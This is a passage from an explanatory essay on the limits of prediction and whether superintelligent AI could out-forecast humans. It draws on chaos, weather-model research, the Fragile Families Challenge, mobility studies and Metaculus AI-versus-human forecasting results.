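But in the same data, chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 5.8, and those of medium-sized firms 6.2. Scores therefore rise with firm size, which is some evidence against the claim that intelligence matters less in bigger and more complicated jobs. AI Impacts suggests that firms may also be accepting less intelligence in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. And we can't learn much about a mind far outside the human range by comparing mayors with doctors.

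AI Impacts accepts part of the argument. It argues that the best possible forecast may get worse as the horizon lengthens, but finding it can still take a great deal of skill, even though each increase in intelligence helps less. It doubts that these diminishing returns would let humans with narrow AI tools compete with a superintelligence, since people are also bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

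Small advantages can also add up. Somebody who wins 52% of even-money bets has almost no advantage on any one bet, but is more than 99.9% likely to be ahead after 10,000 equal bets. A firm run by an AI that made slightly better guesses about hiring, prices and rivals every day could outgrow a human-run firm without a brilliant ten-year plan. Accumulating small advantages wouldn't help with a decision that a planner can make only once.

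### Steering a system that nobody can predict

Critics of the argument from chaos reply that humans plan successfully despite chaotic systems. Farmers raise crops in weather they can't foresee, and engineers have sent people to the Moon, by finding the parts of the world that are regular. The argument that a superintelligence would do little better depends on humans having already found nearly all the useful regularities, which nobody has shown.

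Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that reliably score points and return the ball. They avoid the area between the disks, where the ball is unpredictable. Good players can therefore score very high without being able to predict twelve bounces, so limits on prediction don't necessarily prevent winning.

A player who can intervene during the game needs even less foresight. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball before each bounce, using a camera accurate to a fifth of a millimetre. For a ball that hits the disks nearly head-on, the error would grow to about a millimetre by the next bounce, when the camera would measure again and the machine would correct the path. The machine could keep the ball on a planned route for a thousand bounces, even though the camera's error is two million times the width of an atom.

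Engineers use this principle often. A pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, and this requires no prediction. Experimental fusion reactors contain turbulent plasma by adjusting magnetic fields many times a second. AI Impacts makes a similar point about cloud seeding, which can partly control the weather if operators keep adjusting to what has happened since the day before.

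Correcting for a wrong prediction requires quick feedback and a way to change the outcome. A police force that misjudges where a crowd will gather can send officers to the right square half an hour later, but a general who has launched missiles at the wrong places cannot correct the mistake. Correction also works less well against opponents who are making corrections of their own.

### Weather forecasts beyond two weeks

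Weather is the usual example of a chaotic system in these debates. AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than historical averages. Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit of forecasting at about two weeks, a figure that goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

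In 1969, Edward Lorenz made the stronger argument that weather forecasts could have a time limit that better measurement cannot extend. In pinball, each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds about four more bounces to the forecast. But the atmosphere has swirls of many sizes, and errors in the small ones grow faster than errors in the large ones, so measuring smaller swirls adds less and less time. Suppose measuring the largest swirls allowed an eight-day forecast, and each smaller size added four days, then two, then one, and so on. The total would never reach 16 days, however good the instruments became. Meteorologists call this limit the real butterfly effect.

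Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, and started from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at a given moment in 2020. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and worked backwards through the model to find which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They then made those changes and repeated the process, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

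They did this for 732 starting times. The average error ten days ahead fell by 86%, and the smallest reduction was 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and a 32-day window. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and were still detectably better than chance after 33 days. The changes were about as large as the errors that such reconstructions usually contain.

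Vonich and Hakim needed to know the following month's weather to choose the starting conditions, and they say they have no way to find such conditions in time for a real forecast. Their changes to the starting conditions may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the same conditions to Pangu-Weather, another model, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

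Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, got a similar improvement by leaving the starting conditions alone and adjusting GraphCast itself. One therefore can't tell from a better fit whether the measurements or the model had been wrong. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if these improved the forecasts of both models, which reduced the gap between the models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. Changes that meet this condition are more likely to reflect the real atmosphere.

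AI weather models also lack the real butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which leave out small and fast movements. The models learn how those movements usually affect large weather systems, but don't reproduce their rapidly growing errors. A version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps is useful for 9.3 days, but a version that uses one-hour steps is useful for only 2.0 days. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, models trained on every detail behaved more realistically but forecast about seven times worse.

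The two teams explain the missing butterfly effect differently. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small disturbances may have only a weak effect on large weather systems, in which case the atmosphere is predictable for a month. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the effect's absence to coarse data, so it may reveal little about the atmosphere. Their explanation has better support, because they made something like the butterfly effect appear by changing only the data. However, it doesn't account for the month-long hindsight forecasts of real weather.

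Other forecasters have predicted further ahead by predicting less detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It roughly matched the leading physics-based system, run by the European weather centre ECMWF, and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six of the forecast. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reached a similar standard with a model that learned from more than 10,000 years of simulated climate and made each long-range forecast in a single step.

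| Forecast | How far ahead it was useful | Could anyone have made it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day weather from an AI model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained | 9.1 days | Yes |
| Average of many simulations, by a 2015 estimate | About 23 days | Yes |
| GraphCast with starting conditions chosen in hindsight | 27.5 days | No |
| Slowly changing patterns only | Up to weeks five and six | Yes |

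These forecasts use different standards of success, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but ten days still seems too simple a limit. Forecasters may be able to give a farmer a useful answer about whether next month will be unusually dry, though probably not about whether it will rain on the 30th.

The history of these models is also a reason to be wary of confident claims about the limits of prediction. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well just by learning from past weather. One estimate put the data needed at 10³⁰ years, but current AI models forecast well with about 40 years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the old estimate assumed a forecaster would search for a past day that closely resembled today, whereas neural networks learn general rules from many days that don't closely resemble it.

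### How 160 teams tried to predict children's lives

Nobody has equations for a human life, so researchers have to test how predictable one is by trying to predict it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams worked on the same prediction task with the same data. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, visited the children's homes and given the children tests.

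The teams had 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship the household faced
- whether the main carer had been laid off
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

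Each team could see the outcomes for half of the families while building its model. The organisers hid the rest and used some of them for the final scores.

They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 if every prediction is exactly right and 0 if the predictions are no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

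The organisers also made a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, when the child was nine. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others, so thousands of extra variables and much more elaborate methods added very little.

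The teams used different methods but made similar mistakes. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, and combining predictions barely improved accuracy. The teams mostly mispredicted the same unusual families, such as those with a child whose grades were far above or below average.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the organisers had simply chosen six outcomes that were hard to predict. They used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, from household income to how often a teenager ate breakfast, and trained up to 15,160 models for each one. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were hard to predict. Even for the most predictable, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple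 one.

That makes an unlucky choice of questions an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish a limit for superintelligence. The training data in the original challenge covered about 2,100 families and had about six times as many variables as families, which makes it very hard to distinguish real patterns from coincidences. Cantrell's team used standard methods from well-established software libraries and gave each model at most 50 of the variables. A government with records on 100 million people could learn rarer patterns.

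No amount of learning would recover what the surveys left out. Between the ages of nine and 15, a child may see a parent fall ill, a factory close or an inspiring teacher arrive at the school. Some of these events leave earlier signs in other people's records, such as the factory's accounts, and a better-informed forecaster could use those signs. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives had been hard to predict, and concluded that the reasons may apply well beyond this study.

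Researchers have begun to use models like those behind chatbots. The best known is life2vec, which Savcisens and colleagues trained on the records of millions of Danes. Press reports in 2023 said it was right 78% of the time when predicting whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Half the people in that test group had died. In an ordinary population, perhaps one in 100 people that age would die in four years. If the model were right about 78% of those who died and 78% of those who survived, only about 3.5% of the people it predicted would die would do so.

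*LifeSentence* (2026) describes each event in a person's life in ordinary words and trains an existing language model to continue the story. The model needs less data than life2vec because its earlier training already covered some information about jobs, education and illness. Its invented lives reproduce known social patterns, such as higher pay for graduates and lower pay for mothers. A model can get these group patterns right and still be wrong about most individuals.

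### Where people will be in an hour

People's movements look much more predictable. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu, Blumm and Barabási (2010) studied three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users. The phone mast that handled each call showed roughly where the person was. The researchers asked how well an ideal program could predict a person's location in the next hour from their past locations.

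They measured this with entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe something uncertain. For a typical user, the next location had an entropy of about 0.8 bits, as if the person were choosing at random between fewer than two places. From this they calculated that the best possible program could predict the next location correctly at most 93% of the time on average. This limit was at least 80% for everyone they studied, including people who travelled a lot.

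Much of this is because people stay where they are most of the time. If someone changes location four times a day, a program that always predicts the same place as an hour ago would be right for 20 of the 24 hours, or 83% of the time, without predicting any of the moves. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2018) found that it is much easier to predict where someone will be at a given time than where they will go next. In its data, 20 to 25% of moves were to places the person hadn't visited before.

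Much of the contrast with the Fragile Families results therefore comes from the different questions the studies asked. Song and colleagues asked about the next hour of a routine, while Salganik and colleagues asked about changes over six years. A police force that wants to arrest a known dissident needs only the routine, because the dissident will probably be at home tonight. But past movements may not help it stop somebody's first trip to meet a bomb-maker.

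People can also make themselves less predictable on purpose. If a missile crew rolls a fair ten-sided die to choose among ten shelters, no forecaster has a better than one-in-ten chance of naming the right one, however much it knows about the crew. To do better, it would have to watch the launcher move, see the die or find out that the crew sometimes ignores the roll. Few people make their decisions at random, but an army with something important to hide could easily do so.

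### AI and the best human forecasters

Wars, elections and prices are harder to predict than a commute but easier than a child's whole future. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs contests in which people and AI systems give probabilities for such events and earn points when the answers are known. In September 2026, an AI system won its Metaculus Cup for the first time and another came second, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

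Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

If the best people and the best machines get the same score by different methods, the tie shows only that the limit of what anyone can foresee is at least that high. The remaining errors may be due to chance, or both may still be well below the limit. Chess programs were once about as good as the world champion, and then improved until no human could compete with them.

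The scores themselves don't reveal how much of the error was avoidable. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Suppose the best possible forecast for an event is p, and somebody says f. The expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

If p is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The forecaster's error adds only the 0.01, and a forecaster who said 70% would still expect to score 0.21. But nobody can observe p, and someone who had read a minister's private messages might have known that the event was nearly certain. In that case, most of the 0.21 was avoidable too.

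Good calibration doesn't settle this either. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Someone who forecast the average chance of rain every day would be well calibrated over the years, but they could forecast more accurately by checking the sky each morning.

### What would show that forecasters had reached the ceiling

The clearest evidence would come from running the same piece of history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts came close in a 2006 experiment in which 14,341 people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs on a website and download the ones they liked. The site divided some participants into eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often others in their own world had downloaded each song. The best songs seldom did badly, but the rankings varied a great deal between worlds. One song came first in one world and 40th in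 another.

A forecaster who knew only the songs and the audience's general tastes couldn't have named the winner in every world, because the results differed even though that information was the same. This limit applies only to forecasts based on that information, and someone who also knew who would arrive first and what those people liked might have done much better.

Researchers can't repeat a war eight times, so evidence of a ceiling on political forecasting has to be less direct. One sign would be that forecasts on similar questions stopped improving while the AI systems making them kept getting better at other things. Researchers would also have to show that neither more time nor more information helped. They would need to test systems built in different ways, because the AI models in an earlier study made strongly correlated forecasting errors, and several such models might stop at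 the same score because they shared a blind spot.

Comparing forecasts over different horizons would test Barak and Edelman's claim more directly. Researchers could ask increasingly capable models about events one week, one month, one year and five years ahead. If Barak and Edelman are right, more capable models should keep improving on the short-range questions, while their five-year forecasts should remain close to what a simple rule based on past frequencies would give. If the five-year forecasts kept improving too, the horizon beyond which intelligence stops helping would have to be longer than Barak and Edelman suppose.

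The Metaculus results don't yet show which of these possibilities is right. The questions mostly concern the next few months, and the bots have been level with the professionals for only two seasons. If the bots pull clearly ahead in 2027, the professionals weren't at the ceiling. If neither side improves for several years, even with much better models and more private information, it will be reasonable to suspect that both have reached the ceiling on questions of this kind.
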